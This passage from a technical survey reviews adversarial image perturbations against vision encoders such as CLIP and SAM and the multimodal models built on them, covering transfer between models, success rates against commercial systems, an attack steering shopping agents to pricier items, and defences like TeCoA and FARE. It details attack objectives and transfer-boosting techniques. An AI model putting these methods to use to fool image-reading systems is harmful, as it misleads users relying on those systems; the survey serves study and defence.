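VeSCA takes more computation than the other methods. With the four simplexes on separate graphics cards, it took about 1.1 seconds per step on an image, compared with about 0.5 for UMI-GRAT and 0.4 for the basic method.

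Grounded SAM kept more than half of its clean score under attack, even though it contains SAM's original encoder. A likely reason is that its detector has its own encoder, which the attack does not target. The detector can still find many objects and give SAM a box for each one, and the attack is less effective against boxes than clicks.

Other attacks have worked on systems that reuse SAM's original weights. Zhou and colleagues report that DarkSAM's universal pattern, computed on SAM, worked on HQ-SAM and on PerSAM, which adapts SAM to a particular object. UAP-SAM2's pattern transferred from SAM 2 to SAM2Long, an extension for long videos, but Zhou and colleagues say it is unclear how well such patterns would work on other segmentation systems.

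### Why attacking the whole of SAM transferred worst

Attack-SAM, which computes its loss on the predicted mask, was the weakest attack on every task in Qin and colleagues' comparison. On the road task, it reduced recall to 47.1%, while the basic attack on the encoder reduced it to 34.1%.

Qin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The gradient used to lower the mask's pixel scores passes back through the public mask decoder before it reaches the image encoder, so the attack favours features that this decoder relies on for the chosen prompt. A retrained decoder may rely on different features, which the perturbation may have left nearly intact. An encoder attack instead maximises the change in the features themselves, regardless of how a decoder will use them.

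This cannot fully explain the result on Grounded SAM, which keeps SAM's own decoder. The prompts may be the bigger problem there, because Attack-SAM works best on prompts the attacker anticipated, and Grounded SAM supplies boxes the attacker did not choose.

### Does full fine-tuning protect a model?

LoRA and adapters give little protection against these attacks, but the evidence on full fine-tuning is mixed. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested DINOv2, MAE and MSN, three vision transformers trained on images without labels. They fine-tuned each one to classify ImageNet photographs and then attacked it with perturbations computed on the original encoder. The models classified 10% to 16% of the perturbed images correctly after fine-tuning with LoRA, and 84% to 92% after full fine-tuning.

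*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma et al., 2024) found far less protection. Like PRM, its attack lowers the average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed tokens, but only in the layers where the similarity falls most easily. Across ten datasets and three pre-training methods, the victim models misclassified 93.1% of perturbed images after full fine-tuning, 95.2% with LoRA and 95.3% with adapters. These rates include any mistakes the models would have made on clean images.

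Perturbation size probably explains part of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10/255, while Pulfer and colleagues limited the typical change to about 2.6/255. The choice of layers matters too. An older attack that targets early layers and uses one pattern for all images caused errors on 50.7% of images after full fine-tuning and 66.5% with adapters.

Zheng and colleagues' averages also combine some very different results. When they fine-tuned DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, to read house numbers, their attack caused errors on 37.1% of images after full fine-tuning, 78.0% with LoRA and 90.3% with adapters. Both studies therefore found that full fine-tuning makes a model harder to attack, although the size of the effect differed.

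Which layers were easiest to disturb depended on how the encoder was pretrained. They were the first few in MAE, the middle ones in DINO and the last ones in a model trained on labelled images. Meta initialized SAM's encoder with MAE weights, so its early layers may be vulnerable too. That would help explain UMI-GRAT's success, because its loss also rewards changes to early layers.

None of the encoders in these two comparisons came from SAM. The closest evidence for SAM comes from SAM-Road, whose developers fine-tuned the whole encoder. It still lost 70% of its recall under VeSCA at 10/255, so full fine-tuning did not prevent the attack. Qin and colleagues did not test a version of SAM-Road with LoRA or adapters for comparison, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning reduced the damage.

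## Which weaknesses do CLIP, SAM and other vision encoders share?

An attack that works on two models does not always reveal a weakness they share. What it reveals depends on how much the surrogate and the victim have in common:

- The victim may contain the surrogate's own encoder, as LLaVA contains CLIP's. A successful attack then shows only that the rest of the victim does not repair the damaged features.
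- The two encoders may have different weights but the same training method, like two sizes of CLIP or SAM. Transfer between them suggests a weakness that comes from the method or the training data.
- The encoders may share neither weights nor training method, like CLIP and SAM. Transfer between them would suggest a weakness common to many vision models.

A model fine-tuned from SAM is a mixed case, because it keeps some of the surrogate's weights and changes others.

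### Victims that contain the surrogate's encoder

Many open multimodal models reuse one of two encoders. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) lists LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and OpenFlamingo as using OpenAI's CLIP, and BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP as using EVA-CLIP. An attacker who uses either encoder to perturb an image can expect to damage the image's features in every listed model that shares that encoder.

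Replacing the language model gives little protection. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), one universal perturbation computed on EVA-CLIP made both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 give highly misleading answers, even though they use different language models.

Some tests across several models use the same encoder in each. Zhou and colleagues computed DarkSAM patterns on HQ-SAM and used them against SAM and PerSAM. All three models had ViT-B encoders, and HQ-SAM keeps SAM's original weights, so the patterns were tested on much the same network each time.

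### Task-agnostic attacks on vision encoders

Pulfer and colleagues designed an attack that uses only the encoder, and measured its effect on many tasks. If $f$ is the encoder and μ is its average output over a set of ordinary images, the attack solves:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \cos\left(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\right)$$

This is the objective of Away From Start, except that it subtracts the average first. Some encoders place all images far from the origin, so in an attack that uses cosine similarity, very different images score as similar. Suppose the average is (10, 0), the clean image is at (11, 1) and the perturbed one is at (9, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but after subtracting the average they point in opposite directions and the similarity is −1. In practice the correction strengthened the attack only a little. On MAE, for example, it lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2%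 to 6.2%.

In the main test, Pulfer and colleagues trained simple classification and segmentation layers on top of DINOv2's smallest encoder. They compared their attack with two conventional attacks, each using the output of one task.

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Encoder attack on the class token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Encoder attack on the patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6% |
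| Attack on the classification output | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Attack on the segmentation output | 40.6% | 9.2% |

On each of the two tasks, attacking the patch tokens was almost as effective as the attack designed for that task and more effective than the attack designed for the other task.

The method also worked on other tasks and encoders when the attacker had the encoder's weights. It cut DINOv2's score for retrieving pictures of the same building from 82.1 to 0.6 on the easiest queries, and CLIP's accuracy on a version of ImageNet from 56.0% to 0.03%. It also cut the caption score of PaliGemma, a multimodal model with a SigLIP encoder, from 131.4 to 16.4. Pulfer and colleagues also give examples of SAM drawing the wrong masks.

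All these encoders are therefore easy to fool with full access. That does not mean that the same perturbation fools all of them.

### Transfer between 18 encoders

Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on each of 18 vision transformers and tried them on the others. The transformers were trained with seven methods, including DINO, DINOv2, MAE, MSN and iBOT. All seven methods learn from images without labels or text, so the comparison included neither CLIP nor SAM.

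Most perturbations transferred poorly. Those that did transfer mostly involved DINO and MSN, and Pulfer and colleagues found no pattern to explain why. Perturbations were more likely to transfer between encoders of different sizes trained with the same method, but not consistently.

A follow-up test shows how much these results depend on the attack. It used iBOT as the surrogate and increased the typical perturbation from 2.6/255 to about 6.4/255. The table gives the accuracy of three other encoders under three versions of the attack. The clean scores come from a separate test in the same study.

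| Attack computed on iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Plain projected gradient descent | 75.1% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| With a running average of past gradients | 50.5% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| With random changes to blocks of the image (SIA) | 17.9% | 13.5% | 39.2% |

The plain attack reduced iBOT's own accuracy to 0.1% but hardly affected DINOv2. SIA removed more than half of DINOv2's accuracy at the same perturbation size. Like the random crops in M-Attack, SIA's changes probably keep the perturbation from relying on details that only the surrogate responds to. Even when a plain attack fails to transfer between two encoders, they may share weaknesses that a better attack would find.

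### Transfer between sizes of SAM

SAM's encoder comes in three sizes, each with different weights. Zhou and colleagues found that DarkSAM patterns computed on either the ViT-B or the ViT-L version also misled the other. T-RA also transferred from ViT-B to ViT-H. Together, these results are good evidence that some of SAM's weaknesses come from its training.

The choice of loss affects this transfer too. *DarkLLM* found that losses based on squared error, such as Attack-SAM's, transferred poorly between SAM encoders. The likely reason is that they push the mask scores towards a particular value, and the scale of these scores varies from one encoder to another. *DarkLLM* instead uses binary cross-entropy. For a pixel with score y, this loss is:

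$$\log\left(1+e^{y}\right)$$

SAM already treats a pixel with a score of −4 as background. That pixel adds 36 to the sum in Attack-SAM's loss but only 0.02 to this loss, so pixels already removed from the mask have almost no influence on the attack.

### From CLIP to EVA-CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacked shopping agents, multimodal models that choose products from screenshots. In each of their 200 scenarios, the user asked for the cheaper of two items, and the attacker perturbed the picture of the more expensive one by up to 8/255. This made two open multimodal models with CLIP-based encoders more likely to click on the more expensive item. It also moved that item's embedding towards the average embedding of 500 low-cost products.

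A small additional test compared victims with different encoders. The agent chose the expensive item in 82% of cases with CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. The attack transferred best to EVA-CLIP, which keeps CLIP's training approach. Qian and Kang call the test preliminary and warn against treating the figures as definitive.

The rates are also hard to interpret because each scenario has only two items. An agent that could no longer compare prices and picked at random would choose the expensive item half the time, and all three rates for other encoders are close to that. The perturbation clearly had some effect, since an agent in the main test chose the expensive item only 4% of the time with clean images and 7% with random noise. But the test does not show that the perturbation made EVA-CLIP, SigLIP or InternViT encode the item as cheap, because it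 may only have prevented the agent from comparing prices.

Encoders rely on different parts of an image, which is one obstacle to transferring attacks between them. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Grounding-Driven Attack, compared the 20% of patches that matter most to SigLIP with the 20% that matter most to CLIP. SigLIP shared about 27% of its patches with CLIP ViT-L/14 and 17% with CLIP ViT-B/16, while two random selections would share 20% on average. A perturbation concentrated on the patches CLIP relies on may therefore miss most of those SigLIP relies on.

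### From ordinary classifiers to CLIP

*DarkLLM* also compares universal perturbations from many surrogates on four CLIP encoders that the attackers did not have. The table shows average success rates over seven classification datasets.

| Surrogate | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, an image classifier | TRM-UAP | 53.9% |
| ResNet-152, an image classifier | TRM-UAP | 46.4% |
| A segmentation network | GD-UAP | 41.0% |
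| A convolutional CLIP encoder (ResNet-101) | C-PGC | 37.7% |
| A CLIP vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | C-PGC | 64.0% |
| One CLIP encoder | X-Transfer's loss | 53.0% |
| A pool of CLIP encoders | X-Transfer | 76.5% |

A universal perturbation computed on GoogLeNet, a 2014 model trained only on labelled photographs, worked as well as one computed on a single CLIP encoder with X-Transfer's loss. Universal perturbations must therefore exploit some weaknesses that are not specific to CLIP's training, although the best results came from CLIP surrogates.

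The success rate varied widely between datasets. The GoogLeNet pattern succeeded on 84.0% of images in CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 pixels wide, but on only 24.7% in STL-10, which has larger images and ten classes. The pattern also had little effect on captions, with success rates of 6.6% and 10.0% on two datasets, compared with 21.0% and 18.5% for X-Transfer.

Perturbations computed separately for each image follow the same pattern. In Hu and colleagues' test on CAT-Seg, perturbations made with a surrogate trained on ImageNet labels did considerable damage, but those made with a CLIP surrogate did much more.

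### From an older segmentation network to SAM

*TranSegPGD* (Jia, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used PSPNet, a convolutional segmentation network, as a surrogate for attacking SAM. An ordinary attack on a segmentation network treats every pixel equally, but TranSegPGD first concentrates on pixels that the surrogate still labels correctly. It then shifts to pixels whose predicted probabilities have moved furthest from their values on the clean image, because the researchers expected these errors to transfer best.

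They report that adding this method to three standard attacks made each of them more effective against SAM, but they give the results only as a chart. Their figures for other victims show how transfer declined as the encoders became less alike. With PSPNet on a ResNet-50 encoder as the surrogate, a budget of 8/255 and one of the three combined attacks, the mIoU changed as follows:

| Victim | Encoder | Clean | Attacked |
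|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 2.6 |
| PSPNet | ResNet-101 | 79.1 | 26.4 |
| Segformer | Vision transformer | 77.2 | 42.6 |
| Segmenter | Vision transformer | 78.5 | 53.8 |

SAM's encoder is also a vision transformer, so a partial effect would be unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar one when they attacked SAM with perturbations from an ImageNet classifier.

### Between CLIP and SAM

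Few studies appear to have directly tested whether attacks transfer from CLIP to SAM, or from SAM to systems built on CLIP. Pulfer and colleagues attacked both models with full access but did not test transfer between them. *DarkLLM* can produce one perturbation that fools both, but it uses both as surrogates. Hu and colleagues fooled segmentation models with CLIP perturbations, but those models all contained CLIP encoders. *CrACK* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks systems that combine CLIP and SAM, but it alters the features that pass between the models rather than the image.

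Differences in image size may make transfer harder. Enlarging a perturbation from the 224-pixel width of many CLIP encoders to SAM's 1024 makes each pixel about 4.6 times as wide. A pattern that fills one 16-pixel patch in CLIP would then cover an area equal to about 21 SAM patches, and SAM would process each piece separately.

Some evidence also suggests that attacks may transfer. Meta started SAM's encoder from MAE weights, and Pulfer and colleagues' strongest attack on iBOT reduced MAE's accuracy from 71.5% to 13.5%. This evidence is indirect because the attack was made on iBOT rather than CLIP, and SAM's later training changed the MAE weights.

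### CLIP models that resist each other's attacks

In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026), Fu, Huang and Zhang found that attacks transferred surprisingly little between CLIP models. They tested four OpenAI encoders that had not been hardened against attacks, two of them vision transformers (ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16) and two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). They perturbed images on one encoder with ten plain gradient steps at 1/255, then measured how well the others classified them. On several datasets, ViT-B/32 lost no more than 20% of its accuracy.

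The other encoders also resisted larger perturbations. When Fu and colleagues computed perturbations on ViT-B/32 at 4/255 and 8/255, these encoders kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy. ALIGN, an image-text model from Google, also resisted perturbations computed on CLIP. Its average accuracy over seven datasets fell only from 57.9% to 56.1%.

By contrast, perturbations computed on ResNet-20, a small ordinary classifier, reduced the accuracy of six other ordinary classifiers from 84–93% to 6–15%.

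Fu and colleagues call this resistance proxy robustness and use it for a defence. A perturbation that fools ViT-B/32 usually fails on ViT-B/16, so ViT-B/16 can show ViT-B/32 the right answer. Let $p_T$ be the class probabilities from ViT-B/32, the model in training, and $p_P$ those from the unchanged ViT-B/16. For an image $x^a$ perturbed to fool ViT-B/32, training minimises:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_T(x^a)\,\Vert\,p_P(x^a)\right)$$

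KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Training with this loss alone made the model worse at classifying clean images from other datasets. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues first train the model slowly to match ViT-B/16's outputs for clean images. They then mix the resulting weights back into the model during the main training.

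Under the ten-step attack at 1/255, the defence raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 17.4% to 35.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.9% to 57.8%. At the same budget, AutoAttack, a stronger attack, reduced accuracy to 11.4% for the defended model and 1.7% for the original CLIP.

### Why some attacks transfer between CLIP models and others do not

Fu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, whose universal patterns cut other CLIP models' accuracy by about half to three quarters. Differences between the attacks can explain much of the gap.

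The ten-step attack is fairly weak even with full access to the model. It left the original ViT-B/32 with 17.4% average accuracy, ten times as much as AutoAttack did. An attack that does not fully fool its own surrogate is unlikely to have much effect on other models. The ten-step attack also lacked techniques that improve transfer, such as random crops and ensembles. In Pulfer and colleagues' test, changing only the attack method lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 85.5% to 39.2%.

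The attacks also had different goals. Fu and colleagues' attack raised the loss for one classification task, which it can do by pushing the image just past the surrogate's nearest decision boundary. X-Transfer moves the whole embedding away from its clean value. Hu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in segmentation, where their attack on CLIP's features transferred far better than an attack on a model's training loss.

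The perturbation budget explains less, because the other encoders also resisted attacks at 8/255, which is not much smaller than the 12/255 used in X-Transfer. Results at 1/255 have little bearing on X-Transfer because that budget is so much smaller.

The choice of surrogate may also matter. Fu and colleagues computed all their larger perturbations on ViT-B/32, a small encoder with large patches. Inkawhich and colleagues found that some CLIP models are much better surrogates than others.

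None of this fully explains why plain attacks transferred well between small classifiers but poorly between CLIP models. OpenAI trained all four of its encoders on the same images and captions with the same loss, so if similar training always led models to learn the same non-robust features, perturbations should have transferred well between them. Fu and colleagues suggest that training an image encoder and a text encoder together allows models to develop more differently, but they have not tested this.

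## How well do CLIP-based attacks work on commercial models?

In tests from 2026, the strongest attack computed only on CLIP made ten commercial multimodal models describe the attacker's target image 77% of the time on average, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The rate depends heavily on the model, the budget and the definition of success.

### How studies count a success

In the usual test, the victim model describes both the perturbed image and the target image. A second language model, the judge, compares the two descriptions and gives a score from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score passes a threshold.

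Suppose four perturbed images receive scores of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. The attack success rate is 100% with a threshold of 0.3 but 50% with a threshold of 0.5, although the victim's descriptions are the same. Many studies also report the average score, here about 0.51, because it does not depend on the threshold.

Li and colleagues (M-Attack) and Nie and colleagues (O-Attack) gave their judges the same instructions. Two descriptions score between 0.3 and 0.5 if they share a general theme but are not very similar, and between 0.5 and 0.7 if they have the same subject but differ in perspective or detail. The descriptions therefore need to have the same subject to meet a threshold of 0.5, but not to meet one of 0.3.

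Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for their main results. Nie and colleagues require a score above 0.5, as do Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *GeoThreat*, a study of aerial images. Jia and colleagues also accept a score of exactly 0.5. Whether 0.5 itself counts could matter, because judges seem to give a few round scores especially often. When Li and colleagues tried several thresholds on 1,000 images, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 gave identical success rates for every model and attack, and so did 0.6 and 0.7.

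The weakest attack in Nie and colleagues' comparison succeeded only 0.6% of the time on the ten commercial models, so chance matches between unrelated pictures can explain very little of the stronger attacks' success.

### M-Attack's results in 2025

In 2025, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and on 94% against o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Those tests used 100 images, a budget of 16/255 and the 0.3 threshold. The attack succeeded less often against other companies' models, with rates of 78% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

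Li and colleagues repeated part of the test with 1,000 images and compared M-Attack with AnyAttack, which uses a trained generator to produce its perturbations.

| Victim | M-Attack, 0.3 | M-Attack, 0.5 | AnyAttack, 0.3 | AnyAttack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 61.4% | 41.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 76.3% | 44.4% | 31.4% | 6.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 19.4% | 5.5% | 21.1% | 4.6% |

On GPT-4o, the stricter threshold removes about 30% of M-Attack's successes and 80% of AnyAttack's. On Claude 3.5, it also changes which attack has the higher success rate. AnyAttack often made the victim model's output vaguely match the target's theme, but seldom made it name the right subject.

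### Ten commercial models in 2026

In September 2026, Nie and colleagues compared seven attacks using 1,000 pairs of source and target images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. The average success rate across ten commercial models was 2.1% for AnyAttack, 36.2% for M-Attack, 65.5% for M-Attack-V2 and 77.1% for O-Attack. The comparison also included MPCAttack, which adds two surrogates from outside the CLIP family.

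| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 43.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 79.6% | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 51.4% | 45.5% | 64.6% |
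| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 83.0% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 59.8% | 53.6% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 46.3% | 47.2% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 77.1% |

O-Attack did best on every model, but its lead varied widely. It beat the best earlier attack by 31 points on GPT-5.4, 23 on Step 3.7 and 13 on MiniMax M3, all of which had resisted the earlier attacks. On the other seven models, it led by about 2 to 6 points.

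"Commercial" here means that the researchers accessed the model through a paid service. Anyone can download the weights of at least four of the ten models (Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5), but the attacks did not use the weights. The Gemini model is a small, cheap version, so its result may not hold for larger Gemini models. It is also unclear which version of Grok the researchers tested, because the results list 4.3 and the list of model identifiers has 4.1.

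Newer models can be easier to fool than older ones. With the same surrogates, budget and threshold, M-Attack's success rate fell from 61.4% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4, but rose from 5.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 42.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures come from two studies that used different samples of images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Nie and colleagues also tested 14 other widely used models, most of them with public weights. The average success rate on these was 49.1% for M-Attack, 69.6% for M-Attack-V2 and 81.7% for O-Attack. O-Attack's rates ranged from 49.2% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA-v1.6, which itself has a CLIP encoder. None of the other attacks succeeded more than 23.4% of the time on Seed 2.0.

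### Tests on newer models

Jia and colleagues tested their attack, IAU-FOA, on five newer models in August 2026. Like MPCAttack, it does not rely on CLIP surrogates alone, so its results do not show how well CLIP surrogates work on their own.

| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
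| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

All three attacks did worse on the GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.5, where IAU-FOA had reached a 69.6% success rate. Its rate also fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on 3.7 Flash.

*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found a similar improvement between earlier OpenAI models, with small GPT-5 models resisting its attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. The attacks used ALBEF instead of CLIP as the surrogate, and the victim models' task was to determine whether an image and a text matched.

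Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report higher success rates on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their attack covers parts of the image, asks a multimodal model to describe what remains, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that change the description most when covered. Its best success rates were 97% when it queried the victim model and 93% when it queried an open model instead. The surrogates again included models other than CLIP, and at least one of the study's tests used the looser 0.3 threshold.

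### Smaller perturbation budgets

Nie and colleagues repeated their comparison on six of the ten commercial models with smaller budgets. The table gives the average success rates.

| Attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 12.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 33.2% | 55.7% | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 34.3% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| O-Attack | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

At 12/255, O-Attack was almost as effective as the best earlier attacks at 16/255. Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 affected some models much more than others. O-Attack's success rate fell from 79.7% to 25% on Kimi K2.5 and from 83.2% to 59% on Qwen 3.5. Each model's success rates at the two smaller budgets are whole numbers, so they probably come from about 100 images instead of 1,000.

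There is less evidence for budgets below 8/255. In 2025, M-Attack at 4/255 succeeded on 26% of images against GPT-4o, 11% against Gemini 2.0 and 1% against Claude 3.5, even with the 0.3 threshold.

### Answering questions about the image

A perturbation that changes a model's description of an image might not affect its answer to a specific question. To test this, Nie and colleagues perturbed 300 images from a question-answering dataset and asked six commercial models the original questions about them. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean images to 16.1% under O-Attack, 22.0% under MPCAttack and 29.3% under M-Attack. These scores count partly correct answers. When only exact matches counted, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 12.1% under O-Attack.

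The attack therefore does not depend on one particular request. But these figures measure how often the models answer correctly, not how often they describe the target image. If the original image shows a butterfly and someone asks what colour it is, any wrong answer lowers the score, even one unrelated to the target image. This helps explain why M-Attack halved the models' accuracy even though it made them describe the target only about 40% of the time.

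### More reasoning does not reliably help

Many commercial models can write out their reasoning before answering, and users can often choose how much. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five settings, from no reasoning to extra-high effort. Attack success rates did not fall consistently with more reasoning. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high effort.

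Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning can make the attack stronger, but the evidence is weak. The test probably used about 100 images, since the figures are round, and a six-point difference in a sample that small could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that reasoning doesn't reliably protect against the attack.

The 2025 results were similar. M-Attack succeeded 37% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35% on its reasoning version. It succeeded 78% and 81% of the time on the two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Li and colleagues suggest that the two versions of each model share similar vision components and that the reasoning takes place only in text.

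### Aerial and satellite images

General-purpose attacks may work less well on specialised images. Fu and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of aerial images from two collections, each pair showing different types of land. They used five CLIP models as surrogates, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. Their attack, GeoThreat, matches both the embedding of the whole target image and the patch tokens that matter most for the change.

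Against GPT-5-mini, GeoThreat succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 11.8% for M-Attack. Swapping the source and target in each pair raised the rates to 70.6% and 20.4%, so results can differ considerably depending on which image the attacker perturbs. GeoThreat also reached between 70% and 75% on GeoChat and TeoChat, two models built for this kind of image. No clean image counted as a success on any model.

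GeoThreat also shuffles blocks of the perturbed image at every step, and this simpler part of the method probably accounts for much of the improvement. Like M-Attack's random crops, shuffling discourages patterns that work only in one arrangement. When GeoThreat matched only the whole-image embedding, it still reached 42.2% on GPT-5-mini in the first test, and matching the patch tokens as well added just 7.8 points. AttackVLM, which also matches whole-image embeddings, reached only 8.8% with several surrogates.

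### What the success rates leave out

Two attacks with the same budget can alter an image by different amounts. At 16/255, M-Attack changed each pixel value by about 9 on average and MPCAttack by nearly 11. O-Attack was in between, so its higher success rate does not come simply from using more of the budget. These averages don't measure how many people would notice the change, which also depends on the image, because noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

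Websites and apps often compress images before a model receives them. Jia and colleagues saved perturbed images as JPEGs at quality 75 and tested them on six commercial models. The average success rate fell only a little, from 85.5% to 80.3% for IAU-FOA and from 63.8% to 55.7% for M-Attack-V2. Jia and colleagues did not test resizing. Several of these studies used images only 224 pixels square, far smaller than a phone photograph. An attacker with a larger picture would have to enlarge the perturbation or compute it at full size, and the service might then shrink the image again. Success rates on small test images may therefore not apply to larger images.

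IAU-FOA's 85.5% average came from 100 image pairs. With 1,000 pairs, it averaged 75.0% on the same six models. M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack also did about ten points better on the smaller set, so those 100 pairs were probably easier than most. The main 2025 results and some of the tests at smaller budgets also rely on about 100 images.

Success rates for the same attack differ between laboratories. Nie and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both tested M-Attack-V2 with 1,000 image pairs, a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. Nie and colleagues measured a success rate of 66.7% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 76.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Jia and colleagues measured 50.6% and 63.0%. Jia and colleagues limited descriptions to 25 words and used the same five surrogates for every attack, which may account for some of the gap. These studies therefore don't justify ranking O-Attack, at 77.1%,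 above IAU-FOA, at 75.0%.

A company can update a model or its settings without changing the model's name. Nie and colleagues warn that a result for one version does not apply to others in the same family, and that the same test may give different outputs later. Anyone repeating the test would need the original images, settings and responses.

The judge compares descriptions, not pictures, and is instructed to overlook minor details. In one example from Nie and colleagues, the source image showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. Claude described three sheep in the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top, which has the right animals but keeps part of the source image. Qwen 3.5 also mentioned sheep, but called the picture surreal and digitally manipulated. A different judge or stricter instructions might lead to different scores for such answers.

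The Bard results and later work that Nie and colleagues cite suggest that attacks meant to produce a specified text response transfer less well than attacks that imitate a target image.

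## Which defences reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Developers can harden the encoder, filter images before they reach it, or keep it secret. The evidence is strongest for hardening, but hardening usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and the most robust encoders need adversarial training on billions of images.

### Adversarial fine-tuning with labels and without

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on perturbed ImageNet photographs, using their labels. Let φ be the image encoder in training, ψ the fixed text encoder, $t_k$ a short text naming class k, and $z$ a perturbed version of image $x$, whose correct class is $y$. TeCoA minimises:

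$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \; -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

The loss is low if the image stays closer to the text for its own class than to the text for other classes, even under the worst perturbation the search finds.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with TeCoA. It arranges the embeddings around ImageNet's class names only, which can distort how the encoder represents everything else. Its loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so an embedding could become ten times as long without affecting the loss. A multimodal model built on the encoder would then receive numbers ten times too large.

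Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\mathrm{org}}$, and minimises:

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \; \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The clean image is one of the permitted versions $z$, so the distance between its new and old embeddings can't exceed the worst case that training minimises. This lets a developer put the hardened encoder into an existing multimodal model, because the new embeddings are nearly the same as the ones the rest of the model was trained on.

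Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if an embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most $2d/\lVert\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert$. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. The proof covers the embedding of the whole image, but LLaVA receives patch tokens. How well the replacement works in LLaVA therefore has to be tested.

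The table gives results for attacks with full access to each model. The classification columns show average accuracy over 13 datasets, and the caption columns show LLaVA's scores with each encoder, without retraining.

| Encoder | Classification: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Captions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
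| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
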